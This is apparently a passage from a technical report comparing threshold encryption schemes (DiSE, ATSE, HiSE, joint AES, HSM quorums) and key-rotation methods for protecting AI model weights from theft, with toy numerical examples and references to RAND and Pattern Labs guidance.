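AWS says customers have saved more than $80 million this way. Many of them evidently settle for less control at the key service, but they can still rely on the storage service's own permissions. A laboratory that set up custodians because it did not trust its storage administrators would have less reason to accept less control for the savings.

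### Whether a request for every record is too slow

The usual reply to Dey and colleagues' objection is that asking the custodians about every record takes too long. They put Visa's average at about 5,000 transactions a second and its maximum capacity at 65,000, while DiSE with exponents and proofs manages a few hundred operations a second. With a threshold of 12, a client that reads 10,000 records must perform 720,000 exponentiations, mostly to check the custodians' proofs.

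The version of DiSE built from AES keys, however, can handle about 15 times Visa's maximum transaction rate, according to Agrawal and colleagues' figures. Its custodians do not prove that their replies are correct, but a client can use DiSE's commitment to detect a false reply when decrypting, and can compare the custodians' values when encrypting.

A company with five custodians could therefore approve every record separately without a new scheme. The speed argument is stronger for larger groups, where the number of AES keys grows too fast, and for companies that want proof of every reply.

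### ATSE: one request to encrypt a batch

*Amortized Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Christodorescu, Gaddam and colleagues, 2021) introduced the ATSE scheme for companies in which one trusted program encrypts incoming data and many less trusted programs read it later. The trusted program can encrypt a whole batch after one request to the custodians. The less trusted programs must still make a request for each record they read.

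ATSE relies on a pairing, a function e that takes an element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third. If g and h generate the first two groups, then e(gᵃ, hᵇ) = e(g, h)ᵃᵇ, so the pairing multiplies the exponents a and b without anyone knowing them. It cannot multiply in another exponent, because the result is in the third group and the pairing only takes inputs from the first two.

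The client also needs a short value that fixes the whole batch. It gets one from a Merkle tree, whose leaves are commitments to the records. Each node above the leaves is a hash of the two nodes below it, so changing any record changes the root. Pramanick (2025), in *Threshold Symmetric-Key Encryption for Tabular Data*, sets out the scheme in full. In outline, encryption works as follows:

1. The client builds the tree and sends three custodians the root, the number of records and its own identity.
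2. Each custodian hashes these to a group element, raises it to its share of a secret s, and returns the result.
3. The client combines the replies into the "left key", H(root)ˢ.
4. For each record, the client pairs the left key with a hash of the record's path through the tree. It uses the result to mask the record.

To read one record, a client sends the custodians the root's details and the record's path. Each custodian pairs the two hashes itself and raises the result to its share of s. The custodians' results give the client the key to that record only.

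A toy example shows why both computations give the same key. It represents each group element by its exponent modulo 17. The root hashes to 5, the path hashes to 9, and s is 11. The encrypting client receives 5·11 = 4 and computes 4·9 = 2. For a reader, the custodians start with 5·9 = 11 and compute 11·11 = 2. In a real group, nobody sees these exponents, and a reader cannot compute the left key from a record's key.

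The custodians need the number of records to know how many valid ciphertexts they have approved. Otherwise, a dishonest client could commit to a thousand records and report only one. The root of the tree therefore includes the total number of real leaves.

In ATSE, the left key opens the whole batch, which makes the encrypting program a valuable target. An intruder who resubmits an old encryption request recovers one record in DiSE but the whole batch in ATSE. Smaller batches limit the damage. It would also help if the custodians kept a list of the roots they had approved and refused to approve any of them again.

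Pramanick extends ATSE to tables, so that one request encrypts a whole table and each cell gets its own key. Custodians could release the amount of a payment but not the card number. However, the construction leaves the encrypting client's identity out of the hash, so any client with permission to encrypt could submit a row commitment copied from someone else's table, get that row's left key, and read the whole row. Implementers should add the identity back to the hash.

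### HiSE: one reply for a stretch of records

Analysts read data more often than the company encrypts it, and Dey and colleagues found decryption to be a major bottleneck when they tried to deploy ATSE. They also noticed that typical queries cover a continuous period. Their scheme, HiSE, arranges the records in time order as the leaves of a binary tree, and one reply from the custodians is enough to decrypt every record below one node.

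With eight records, the tree has three levels below the root. Each record's path lists the turns from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right:

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

Suppose an analyst may read records 3 to 6. The client makes two requests, one for node 01, which covers records 3 and 4, and one for node 10, which covers records 5 and 6. A single request wouldn't work because the only node above all four is the root, which would also open the other four records. Records 1 to 4 would take one request, and records 2 to 7 would take four. In a tree of about a million records, any run of consecutive records needs at most 38 requests.

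The custodians hold shares of two secrets, α and β, and the value g^β is public. To encrypt a batch, the client obtains z = H(root)^α from the custodians. As in ATSE, the hash also covers the client's identity and the number of records. For each record, the client picks a random r and masks the record with e(gʳ, z). It stores the masked record along with gʳ and H(node)ʳ for every node on the record's path below the root.

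To open a node, the custodians return z·H(node)^β. The factor H(node)^β hides z, so the client cannot open the rest of the batch. The client pairs the reply with gʳ and divides by e(g^β, H(node)ʳ). The factors that contain β cancel, leaving the record's key, e(gʳ, z).

In the toy version modulo 17, let α = 11 and β = 4, and let the root hash to 5, node 01 to 3, and node 10 to 7. Then z is 5·11 = 4. The custodians reply with 4 + 4·3 = 16 for node 01 and 4 + 4·7 = 15 for node 10.

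| Record | r | Key (r·z) | Stored value for its node | Key recovered from the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6·3 = 1 | 6·16 − 4·1 = 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 2·3 = 6 | 2·16 − 4·6 = 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 9·7 = 12 | 9·15 − 4·12 = 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 13·7 = 6 | 13·15 − 4·6 = 1 |

If the client uses the reply for node 01 on record 5, it gets 9·16 − 4·12 = 11 instead of 2. Record 5 has no stored value for node 01, so the β parts do not cancel.

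Because r is random, a dishonest client could produce many valid ciphertexts of the same record after one approval. HiSE prevents this by including a hash of gʳ in each leaf's commitment.

The custodians can log each subtree that a client opens, but the client identifies it only by its hash, which does not show what records the subtree contains. To restrict an analyst to records 3 to 6, the custodians therefore need either a copy of the tree or proof of the node's position. The neighbouring hashes on the path to the root provide that proof and take up 32 bytes per level.

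### A new pairing assumption

HiSE's privacy depends partly on ℓ-masked BDDH, an assumption that Dey and colleagues introduced. Roughly, the assumption is that a client who has collected replies for ℓ different nodes still cannot tell the key of a record outside those nodes from a random value. They prove that it holds in the generic group model, where an attacker can multiply and pair group elements but cannot exploit how a computer represents them. The proof rules out a purely algebraic shortcut but does not cover attacks that use the structure of a particular elliptic curve. The assumption has also had far less scrutiny than DDH.

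A large quantum computer could compute the secret exponents in either ATSE or HiSE. Neither scheme suits records that must stay secret for decades.

### Speed and storage

Dey and colleagues implemented both schemes, with proofs of every custodian's reply, and tested them with 6 to 24 custodians. To measure throughput, they ran all the custodians on one 16-core server and the client on another, with a round trip of about 5 milliseconds. These are the rates in records a second for 1 KB records in batches of 100:

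| Threshold | ATSE decryption | HiSE decryption | ATSE encryption | HiSE encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 469 | 5,754 | 8,463 | 2,940 |
| 6 of 12 | 235 | 5,506 | 8,192 | 2,916 |
| 12 of 24 | 117 | 5,222 | 7,700 | 2,854 |

HiSE's reported advantage over ATSE in decryption is 12 to 70 times in latency and 10 to 65 times in throughput, although the measurements include a throughput gain of only about 8 times for a threshold of two of six. The gain grows with the threshold because an ATSE client checks every custodian's proof for each record, while a HiSE client checks them once per subtree. For a single record, HiSE is only about two to three times as fast.

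HiSE also cuts traffic. To open a batch of 10,000 records with six custodians, an ATSE client receives 28.8 megabytes of replies, while a HiSE client receives about 1.2 kilobytes for one subtree.

HiSE encrypts more slowly than ATSE because the client computes a value for every level of the tree. Its rate drops from about 2,900 records a second in batches of 100 to 1,900 in batches of 10,000, while ATSE stays near 8,700. The stored values add 448 bytes to each record in the smaller batches and 784 in the larger ones, plus about 64 bytes per record for the tree. A 1 KB record therefore grows by at least half. With large batches, new data also waits longer before the client can encrypt and store it.

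A query takes longer when no single subtree covers its records. With 24 custodians, reading 100 records took 0.33 seconds when one subtree covered them and 0.55 seconds in the worst case. If the records are scattered through the tree, the client may need a separate request for each, and HiSE loses most of its advantage. Boneh, Nema and colleagues (2026) describe a public-key scheme without this limit, in which one constant-size key decrypts exactly a chosen set of ciphertexts. Because it is public-key, it does not by itself give custodians control over who encrypts.

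### A separate key for each minute

A payment company could also keep ordinary envelope encryption and use a new data key every minute. Dey and colleagues object to a key that covers a large part of the data set, and their objection is much weaker when a key covers only as much data as a typical query reads.

At Visa's average rate, there are 18 million transactions in an hour. If each record is 1 KB, that is 18 gigabytes, which a client can decrypt with AES-GCM in about 18 seconds after unwrapping 60 data keys. Each key covers one minute, so the custodians could still refuse or log access minute by minute. With HiSE, the same records would take one server about 50 minutes and add at least 9 gigabytes of storage.

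HiSE provides two protections that encrypting each minute of records under its own key does not. An analyst approved to see ten records from a minute cannot read the others, and a client that has read the data cannot use what it received to forge more records. A company that needs either protection has a reason to accept HiSE's overhead, but one whose analysts always read whole minutes would do better with the simpler key per minute.

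### Choosing keys for model weights

A server that runs a model normally needs all of its weights. If the laboratory encrypted the 953,675 pieces of its file with HiSE, the server would request every subtree and the custodians would have to approve them all. At the rate for three of six custodians, the extra work would take less than three minutes, assuming that, apart from hashing and masking, a 1 MiB piece takes little more time than a 1 KB record. But the laboratory would gain almost nothing, because the server would still end up with the complete model.

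Larger units are more useful. Google splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and gives each chunk its own data key, so a stolen data key exposes only one chunk. A chunk gets a new key when it changes. This is good evidence that a company can manage such keys at enormous scale, but Google's system is for general storage and uses a central key service. The case for doing the same with model weights under threshold custodians rests on reasoning about how laboratories use the files.

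Suppose the laboratory splits its terabyte into 250 shards of 4 gigabytes, each with its own data key. Even DiSE with exponents and proofs could release all 250 keys in about half a second at the laptop's rate. If several machines run the model together and each loads only some of the shards, a thief on one machine gets only those shards. The custodians could also refuse to release keys for shards a machine doesn't need. None of this helps if every machine holds the full model, or if one loading program fetches all the keys and passes them on.

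Three custodians could approve loading a named model on named machines for one hour, and their servers could then release the individual keys under that approval, so the custodians wouldn't have to approve 250 requests by hand. If someone noticed a theft halfway through, the servers could withhold the remaining keys. An incomplete set of weights is less useful to a thief than a complete one, but someone with enough computing power might retrain the missing part.

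Giving each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) its own key has a clearer benefit. If one key covers the whole training run, a thief who steals it in April can use it in June to decrypt the finished model. With separate keys, a key stolen in April opens only one April checkpoint. A run that saves every hour for three months needs about 2,200 keys, few enough for any of the threshold schemes if servers can approve encryption automatically. The benefit is smallest near the end of training, when the latest checkpoint may be almost as good as the final model.

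Oracle recommends coarser keys in its own product for some of the same work. It says AI training, checkpoint processing and inference can benefit from bucket-level keys, because programs that read many objects in parallel then make fewer calls to the key service. This makes sense for a training set of millions of small files, but a few hundred keys per model would hardly burden a key service.

If the laboratory runs the model in three data centres, it can also encrypt each site's copy under a different data key. A key stolen from one site then can't decrypt ciphertext stolen from another, though a thief who takes both from the same site still gets the whole model. This protection is lost if the laboratory uses a single data key and wraps it separately for each site, because anyone who steals that data key can decrypt all three copies.

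## What each compromised machine gives away

Separate keys for shards, checkpoints and data centres limit what a thief can read with any one key. But a client that runs the model must hold its data keys, and then the weights, unencrypted, so an intruder on the client can take the weights even if no machine ever assembles the key-encryption key. Whether keeping that key split is worth the effort depends on what an attacker could gain from the other machines.

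The table compares five designs under the laboratory's three-of-five threshold. In the DiSE column, the client encrypts the data directly as DiSE messages. In the joint AES column, the custodians run AES for every block and the client never receives a key. In the last column, the custodians share a key-encryption key and unwrap one data key at a time. The client "afterwards" is one that has lost its approval but kept everything it saw while approved.

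| Attacker controls | Reassembled AES key | HSM with quorum | DiSE | Joint AES | Wrapped data key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored ciphertext | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Two custodians | Nothing | Nothing, if the module holds | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Client during use | Every file under that key | The open file and its data key | The open messages | The blocks it receives, but no key | The open file and its data key |
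| Client afterwards | Every file under that key | That file | Those messages | Those blocks | That file |
| A malicious custodian | Can cause a false key, or learn the true one from visible shares | One approval | Can spoil files, unless replies carry proofs | Can abort the computation | Can spoil wrapped keys, unless the client checks |
| The dealer | Every file under that key | No dealer, but backups exist | Every message, unless the setup avoids a dealer | No dealer | Every file, unless the setup avoids a dealer |

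### Stolen ciphertext and corrupt custodians

A thief who steals only ciphertext can't read it today but can keep it for later. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) warns that the thief may wait for a break-in at the key service or for a quantum computer. AES-256 has no known weakness to quantum computers, so the weak point is the connection that delivered the data key to the client. A thief who also recorded that connection could one day break its key exchange and read the data key, unless the connection used a quantum-resistant method. A key that custodians reassemble on an offline machine never crosses a network, so there is no such connection to record.

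A quantum computer would also break versions of DiSE that publish gˢ, even if the thief had recorded no traffic. The lattice version by Sinha and colleagues avoids this weakness.

Two corrupt custodians get nothing in any column, but the attacker then has to deceive or bribe only one more custodian instead of three. The two can also watch requests, and in DiSE they can tell when the laboratory opens its weight file. The joint AES entry is based on MiniMPC running on Shamir shares, because Maestro, the faster protocol for three servers, tolerates only one corrupt server.

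### The client during use and afterwards

When the client reassembles a key, an intruder on that machine can decrypt everything the key protects. Splitting a separate key for each file limits the exposure to the file being opened, but the custodians must then keep a share for every file. If the laboratory splits one key for its whole archive, the intruder can decrypt the archive as soon as the laboratory opens any file.

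An HSM or a shared key-encryption key gives the client one data key, while DiSE gives it the key to one message. If the laboratory encrypts the weight file as a single message, the intruder gains just as much with DiSE. When the laboratory saves a new version of the file, DiSE always derives a new key, but a laboratory that wraps data keys has to remember to generate one.

In joint AES, the client receives the AES outputs for its own file's counter values, and these outputs reveal nothing about other blocks. The custodians must choose the counter values, because a client that chose them could request the outputs for another file. A client that needs all the weights still gets them, but it has no short key to pass on.

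An intruder who is present during use can also send new requests in the client's name, and custodian servers that approve automatically will answer them. An intruder who arrives after the client has erased its keys finds none, unless the operating system wrote one to disk in a swap file or crash dump.

### Wrong answers and dealers

Checking a wrapped data key for errors caused by false replies is much easier than checking a terabyte of data. Before erasing the original, the client can have each of the ten groups of three custodians unwrap the 32-byte key, then compare the results. If at most two custodians are malicious, at least one group is entirely honest, so the comparison reveals a spoiled key.

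In joint AES, an abort does not show which custodian caused it. Each custodian belongs to six of the ten possible groups, so if one is malicious, the laboratory might need seven attempts to find a group that works. With an HSM, a malicious custodian can only withhold an approval or give one it should have refused.

A dealer is a danger only while it holds the secret. Le Mouël and colleagues remove the dealer from the version of DiSE that uses exponents, and the version that uses AES keys can also work without one. Each of the ten AES keys has to stay hidden only from the two custodians who do not hold it, so any of its three holders can generate it and send it to the other two holders over private connections. The three should then compare hashes of the key, in case the sender gave the other two different values.

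An HSM and joint AES need no dealer unless the laboratory imports an existing key. The machine that supplies that key is then effectively a dealer. A quorum of backup holders can also recover an HSM's key.

### One valuable file and one exposed client

A sceptic can argue that the threshold scheme protects the wrong key. Suppose the laboratory has one valuable model that it will use for years. The key-encryption key opens the weight file, but so does the data key, which is in the memory of every server that loads the model. Either key is enough for a thief who wants this file, so compromising one of those servers exposes it whether or not the design uses a threshold.

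Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder has a 5% chance each year of getting into the servers that run the model, and a 1% chance of getting into any particular key server. With one key server, the laboratory's yearly risk of losing the weights is about 5.95%. With five custodians that fail independently, the chance that an intruder compromises three of them in the same year is about 0.001%, which brings the total risk down to 5.00%, a reduction of about a sixth.

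The data key is also much easier to smuggle out than the weights. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, suggests limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, for example to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take 285 years to copy out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it acceptable to keep encrypted weights in less secure places such as cloud storage, but a thief who has the data key can copy the ciphertext from there and avoid the limit.

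### What the custodians still control

The sceptic's argument is weaker for a laboratory with many files. Suppose it has 200 models, each encrypted under its own data key, and an intruder breaks into a client that is using one of them. The intruder gets that model's key but can't unwrap the other 199 without the custodians. If the client had reassembled one key for the whole archive, the intruder could decrypt all 200 models.

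The custodians can also refuse, limit and log later requests. If they allow each client one new file a day, an intruder the laboratory discovers after three days has opened at most a few more models, and the logs show which ones. An intruder with the archive's master key could decrypt everything on another computer, leaving no record beyond the original approval.

A master key that clients assemble can also be exposed long after they use it. If the laboratory reassembles the key on 50 different machines over ten years, a copy may survive on any of them, perhaps in a backup or on a discarded disk. With a shared key-encryption key, those machines could have kept only the data keys they used.

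The custodians also remove a larger share of the risk when the client is rarely exposed. If the laboratory opens an archived model only twice a year, under supervision, the chance of an intruder on the client might be 0.1% a year instead of 5%. If each key server still has a 1% risk, moving from one server to five custodians cuts the total from about 1.1% to 0.1%.

This defense fails when only one file matters, because a laboratory whose other 199 models are obsolete gains little from keeping them closed. It also fails for any file whose data key the client has kept, because refusing further requests for that file achieves nothing. If a client has standing permission to open everything, as a backup server might, an intruder there can open every file in the archive, one logged request at a time, unless the custodians limit the rate or someone reads the log.

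Most of the defense does not depend on a threshold. A single HSM also keeps other files unreadable, and it can refuse, limit and log requests. Sharing the key-encryption key among custodians adds protection against failures of the HSM, its administrators and its backups. The laboratory should therefore weigh the cost of custodians against the likelihood of those failures, not against the whole risk of theft.

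### How laboratories are advised to encrypt weights

RAND's report describes five security levels for model weights, based partly on interviews with 32 experts, including senior security staff at leading AI companies. The levels are benchmarks for judging protection and do not describe any particular laboratory's practices.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
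| 1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | At least 256-bit encryption, with keys in a key management system |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights and keys; several people approve each full copy |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | A key that attested hardware generates and never releases |
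| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights in an isolated network or in HSM-like devices; no way to recover a lost key |

At level 3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, and would require a senior executive to be among those who approve each copy. This quorum applies to copying the file, and a quorum for decrypting it would be a separate rule.

The HSM-like devices at level 5 would meet the sceptic's objection because they would hold the weights and run the model without releasing them. An intruder on the surrounding computer would get only the model's outputs. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's framework to research ideas and keep the levels for weights.

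*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends the simpler approach of encrypting model weights at rest and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM) for decryption on demand.

Encryption helps only if it covers every copy of the weights, so this comparison is irrelevant if an unencrypted copy is left behind. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for RAND's level 5, says in the talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own laptops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that training normally leaves an unencrypted copy outside the protected system, and that the laboratory should destroy this copy once it has encrypted the model.

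### Releasing a key to attested hardware

Attested hardware reduces the client's exposure, which no arrangement of custodians can do. It runs programs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, and isolates the enclave's memory even from the operating system. It can also prove what software the enclave is running by signing an attestation document that contains hashes of that software.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design in which a key service holds the key-encryption key and releases data keys only to an approved enclave:

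1. The enclave loads the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key. It connects to the key service through the host computer, over an encrypted channel.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and sends the service an attestation document that includes the public key.
3. The service checks the hardware's signature and compares the software hashes with those it accepts.
4. It unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the temporary public key and sends it back.
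5. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The host relays the messages but cannot read the data key, because the temporary private key never leaves the enclave. An attacker who copies and resends an old attestation document also gains nothing, because the service's reply is useless without the matching private key.

The accelerator chips that do most of a model's computation need the same protection. Ideally, only the accelerator can obtain the data key, and the main processor passes along ciphertext it cannot read. Otherwise, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, which leaves two places where an attacker might find them unencrypted.

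Attestation proves which program is running, but the program may still be unsafe. RAND's example is code that returns a single weight on request, which a thief can run repeatedly to extract all the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could bring back a retired enclave with a known flaw if the key service still accepts its hashes. The service must also reject enclaves in debug mode, because an attacker can inspect their memory.

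Current hardware has gaps too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a preliminary draft for security level 5, calls for accelerators that isolate their own memory and keep keys in a secure element that the host cannot reach. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on an enclave in the main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and makers of commercial chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers the company's attested service for running models, also excludes attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing the chip. It lists the processor, the NVIDIA accelerator and Intel's attestation service among the components that customers have to trust.

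### Combining attestation with custodians

Three custodians could replace the single key service in the five steps. Each would check the attestation document and encrypt its partial reply under the enclave's public key, and the enclave would combine the replies. The custodians would then be approving a particular program as well as a particular client, and an intruder on the host would get neither the data key nor the weights unless the enclave's hardware protection was broken.

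This arrangement would fix a weakness in the most convenient version of the reference design, where the cloud provider that runs the model also runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the key's access policy to allow decryption. With custodians in five separately administered accounts, the attacker would have to edit three policies. If each provider hosted at most two custodians, no provider could unwrap the data key alone.

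For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to decrypt the weights. Custodians could also stay offline until then, and an intruder would have to wait for three of them to come online.

All five custodians would still rely on the same hardware maker's signature, so an attacker who stole the maker's signing key could deceive them all at once. A flaw in the approved program would have the same effect. Adding custodians would not help, so the laboratory would need independent reviewers to check the program.

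RAND's level 4 requirement is harder to meet with custodians, because the key that encrypts the weights must stay inside the attested hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean that the key service should also run inside the enclave, and point out that some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. The laboratory could put each custodian in its own enclave and split the key-encryption key among them. It could then still decrypt the weights if two of these enclaves restarted and lost their shares. It is debatable whether this satisfies RAND's wording, because the data key would have to travel from the custodians' enclaves to the one that runs the model.

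The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to recommending threshold custody. It calls for two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on protected models or their keys. If the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must have the highest of five levels of vetting. A laboratory may enforce this by splitting the cryptographic secret or by using an approval workflow. An HSM that checks two signatures would therefore comply, even though it holds the whole key.

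This draft, RAND's report, and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not report that any developer holds its weight keys in threshold shares. This is only weak evidence that nobody does, because RAND advises laboratories at level 4 to treat details of their weight security as sensitive, so a developer with such a system might have good reason not to publish it.

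## Changing keys and custodians without re-encrypting everything

If a file must stay secret for ten years, some of its custodians will leave in that time and most of their servers will be replaced. Shares also leak, and the laboratory will eventually have to replace a key. These changes are easiest to handle in designs that wrap a random data key under a shared key-encryption key, because most changes then alter only a few dozen bytes per file, and hardest in designs that derive the data key from the shared key.

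The laboratory may have to do three different jobs:

- Refreshing the shares gives the custodians new shares of the same key. The files and wrapped keys stay as they are.
- Replacing the key-encryption key means unwrapping every data key and wrapping it again.
- Replacing the data key means decrypting the file and encrypting it again. This takes about 17 minutes for one terabyte, and the laboratory has to replace every copy.

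Refreshing the shares is enough when one or two have been stolen. Three stolen shares require a new key-encryption key, and a client that kept a copy of the data key requires a new data key. None of these changes helps against a thief who already has both the data key and the ciphertext.

Replacing the data key means rewriting the terabyte in every design. The other two jobs vary:

| Design | Refreshing the shares | Replacing the long-term key |
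|---|---|---|
| Data key split by Shamir's scheme | 20 short messages, then new paper copies | No such key |
| HSM with a quorum | No shares to refresh | Re-wrap 60 bytes |
| Data key derived with exponents | 20 short messages | Rewrite the terabyte |
| Data key encrypted with DiSE, exponents | 20 short messages | Replace about 100 bytes |
| Data key encrypted with DiSE, AES keys | Impossible | Replace about 100 bytes |
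| Data key wrapped with joint AES | 20 short messages | Re-wrap 60 bytes |
| Data key split, each share wrapped | Replace 305 bytes | Replace 61 bytes per custodian key |

### Adding a sharing of zero

If shares never change, an intruder can collect them over several break-ins. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) describes an intruder who copies one server's share in the first month and another's during a later break-in, and eventually has enough without controlling three servers at once. If an intruder has a 1% chance each year of getting into any particular custodian's server, the chance of collecting three of five unchanged shares over ten years is about 0.75%. If the custodians refresh their shares every year, it falls to about 0.01%.

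The method, which Sharma and Srivastava credit to Herzberg and colleagues (1995), is to add shares of zero to the existing shares. Each custodian picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and sends every other custodian its value at that custodian's number. With five custodians, that makes 20 messages. Each custodian then adds everything it has received, and its own value, to its old share. In the toy example modulo 17, suppose the five polynomials add up to 2x + 6x²:

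| Custodian | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 2x + 6x² | 8 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| New share | 10 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Custodians 1, 2 and 3 still recover 3·10 − 3·14 + 6 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17. A thief who stole shares 1 and 2 before the refresh and share 3 after it gets 3·2 − 3·3 + 6 = 3 instead of 11. A thief who steals only two shares in each period learns nothing, regardless of the number of periods.

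A dishonest custodian could use a polynomial with constant term 1, which would change the secret to 12, and no wrapped key would open. Sharma and Srivastava have each custodian publish commitments that let the others check the constant term and identify a cheater. Le Mouël and colleagues have the custodians evaluate the function on one input with both old and new shares and compare the results. With either method, everyone should keep the old shares until the check succeeds.

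The version of DiSE built from AES keys, which is the most conservative DPRF, cannot use this method because changing any of its ten keys changes every output. Any keys a thief collects from its custodians therefore stay useful until the laboratory replaces all ten. Joint AES, whose custodians hold shares of a single AES key, allows refreshes and has no known quantum weakness. A lattice DPRF could offer both.

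### Why custodians must erase old shares

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a threshold signature design that uses the same kind of refresh, states that old shares become useless afterwards. That is true only if fewer than three shares from any one period survive. If the thief who has the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 later finds custodian 3's old share, 14, in a forgotten backup, the formula gives 3·2 − 3·3 + 14 = 11, which is still the key.

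The values that custodians exchange during a refresh are as dangerous as the old shares. A thief who has custodian 3's new share, 6, and the total it added, 9, can subtract to recover the old share. Custodians must therefore erase both the old shares and the exchanged values, including from backups, but they cannot prove to one another that they have.

A refresh also doesn't stop a client that has copied a data key from using it to decrypt the file, because the refresh changes only the shares of the key-encryption key. The key-encryption key, the data key and the encrypted file stay the same.

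### Handing the key to new custodians

A related protocol transfers the key to a different group and can change the threshold. Suppose the laboratory wants to move from three of five to four of seven:

1. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 multiply their refreshed shares by the Lagrange weights. This gives 13, 9 and 6, which add up to 11 modulo 17.
2. Each of them uses its result as the constant term of a new random polynomial with three further coefficients, because the new threshold is four.
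3. Each sends every new custodian one value of its polynomial.
4. The new custodians add up the values they receive. The totals are shares of 11, with a threshold of four.

The weight file, its wrapped key and any derived keys remain valid. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) combines this transfer with a refresh, in which the new group adds its own randomness so that its shares are independent of the old ones.

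Three former custodians who kept their old shares could still rebuild the key, because it has not changed. If three leave on bad terms, the laboratory should also replace the key-encryption key. With an HSM, removing the three from the policy would be enough.

### Replacing the key-encryption key

The laboratory's single file needs one unwrapping and one wrapping. For a million files, the wrapped keys total 60 megabytes with joint AES. At the speeds researchers have measured, and if unwrapping is as fast as wrapping, three servers running joint AES could process them all in about four and a half minutes. DiSE with exponents and proofs would take a little over an hour.

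With DiSE, the client that rewraps the data keys has access to every one of them, so it should run offline or under close supervision. With joint AES, the custodians can keep each data key in shares between unwrapping and rewrapping, so no machine holds the whole key.

After a key-encryption key is stolen, re-wrapping protects a file only if the thief has not already copied its old wrapped key, which the stolen key can still open. The laboratory should therefore also replace the data keys of any files whose wrapped keys the thief could have reached.

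### The trouble with derived keys

If the custodians derive data keys with a DPRF, changing the master key changes every data key. In the toy group modulo 103, the weight file's label hashes to 64, and the master key 11 gives the data key 64¹¹ = 14. Changing the master key to 13 gives 64¹³ = 76, which cannot decrypt the existing file. A laboratory with 200 one-terabyte models would have to re-encrypt all of them, which takes one machine about 56 hours. Encrypting whole files directly with DiSE causes the same problem.

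The simplest approach is to keep the old master key for old files and use the new one for new files. *Ember* (2026), a messaging system, does this with its conversation keys, keeping old versions only to decrypt stored messages. With this approach, the custodians must guard and refresh every version for as long as any file depends on it, and a leaked old version still exposes the old files. The new master key must also be independent of the old one. *Ember* computes each new key from the current key and public labels, so anyone who steals the current key can compute the next one.

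A better remedy is to encrypt the data under a random key and wrap that key under the output of the distributed pseudorandom function (DPRF), because changing the master key then requires replacing only the 60-byte wrapped key.

Some DPRFs even let a storage server make this change without seeing the data key. The exponent version is key-homomorphic, which means that multiplying the outputs under two keys gives the output under their sum. Suppose the client represents its data key as the group element 9 and stores 9·14 = 23 (mod 103). To move from master key 11 to 13:

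1. The custodians send the storage server the difference, 2.
2. The server computes 64² = 79 and replaces 23 with 23·79 = 66.
3. A client later obtains 76 from the custodians and divides 66 by it, which gives 9 again.

Jarecki and colleagues used a similar idea to build an updatable version of their key service. A short token updates the value stored beside each file, while the data keys stay the same.

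The difference must be protected, because a thief who has the old master key can add the difference, here 2, to get the new one. Someone with write access can also change the data key that clients recover by multiplying the stored value by another number, so the file still needs a commitment string. The scheme is also vulnerable to quantum attack. DiSE as it stands cannot use this shortcut, because its generator turns the DPRF's output into a stream that no longer has the multiplicative structure.

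In principle, the server could update the whole file in the same way, but with 32-byte pieces this would take about 31 billion exponentiations. At a tenth of a millisecond each, they would take 36 days on one processor core, compared with 17 minutes for ordinary re-encryption.

### Starting without a dealer

Replacing a shared key means generating a new one, and a dealer who creates it is a new risk each time. TDiSE, a dealer-free version of DiSE by Le Mouël and colleagues, avoids this risk by adding random numbers from all the custodians to form the secret. If five custodians choose 4, 9, 2, 16 and 14, the sum is 45, so the secret modulo 17 is 11. Each custodian publishes a commitment to its share of the sum. The custodians then test the function on a hash of the public parameters and commitments.

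The test compares the result from three custodians with the result from all five, and confirms that two are not enough. It is meant to catch a custodian who hands out inconsistent shares. Le Mouël and colleagues argue that checking one group of three is sufficient, but a cheater who can predict the group can pass the check. For example, if custodians 4 and 5 end up with shares 8 and 16 instead of 1 and 15, custodians 1, 2 and 3 still recover 11, and so do all five together, but custodians 1, 4 and 5 recover 6. There are only ten possible groups of three, so the laboratory should test them all.

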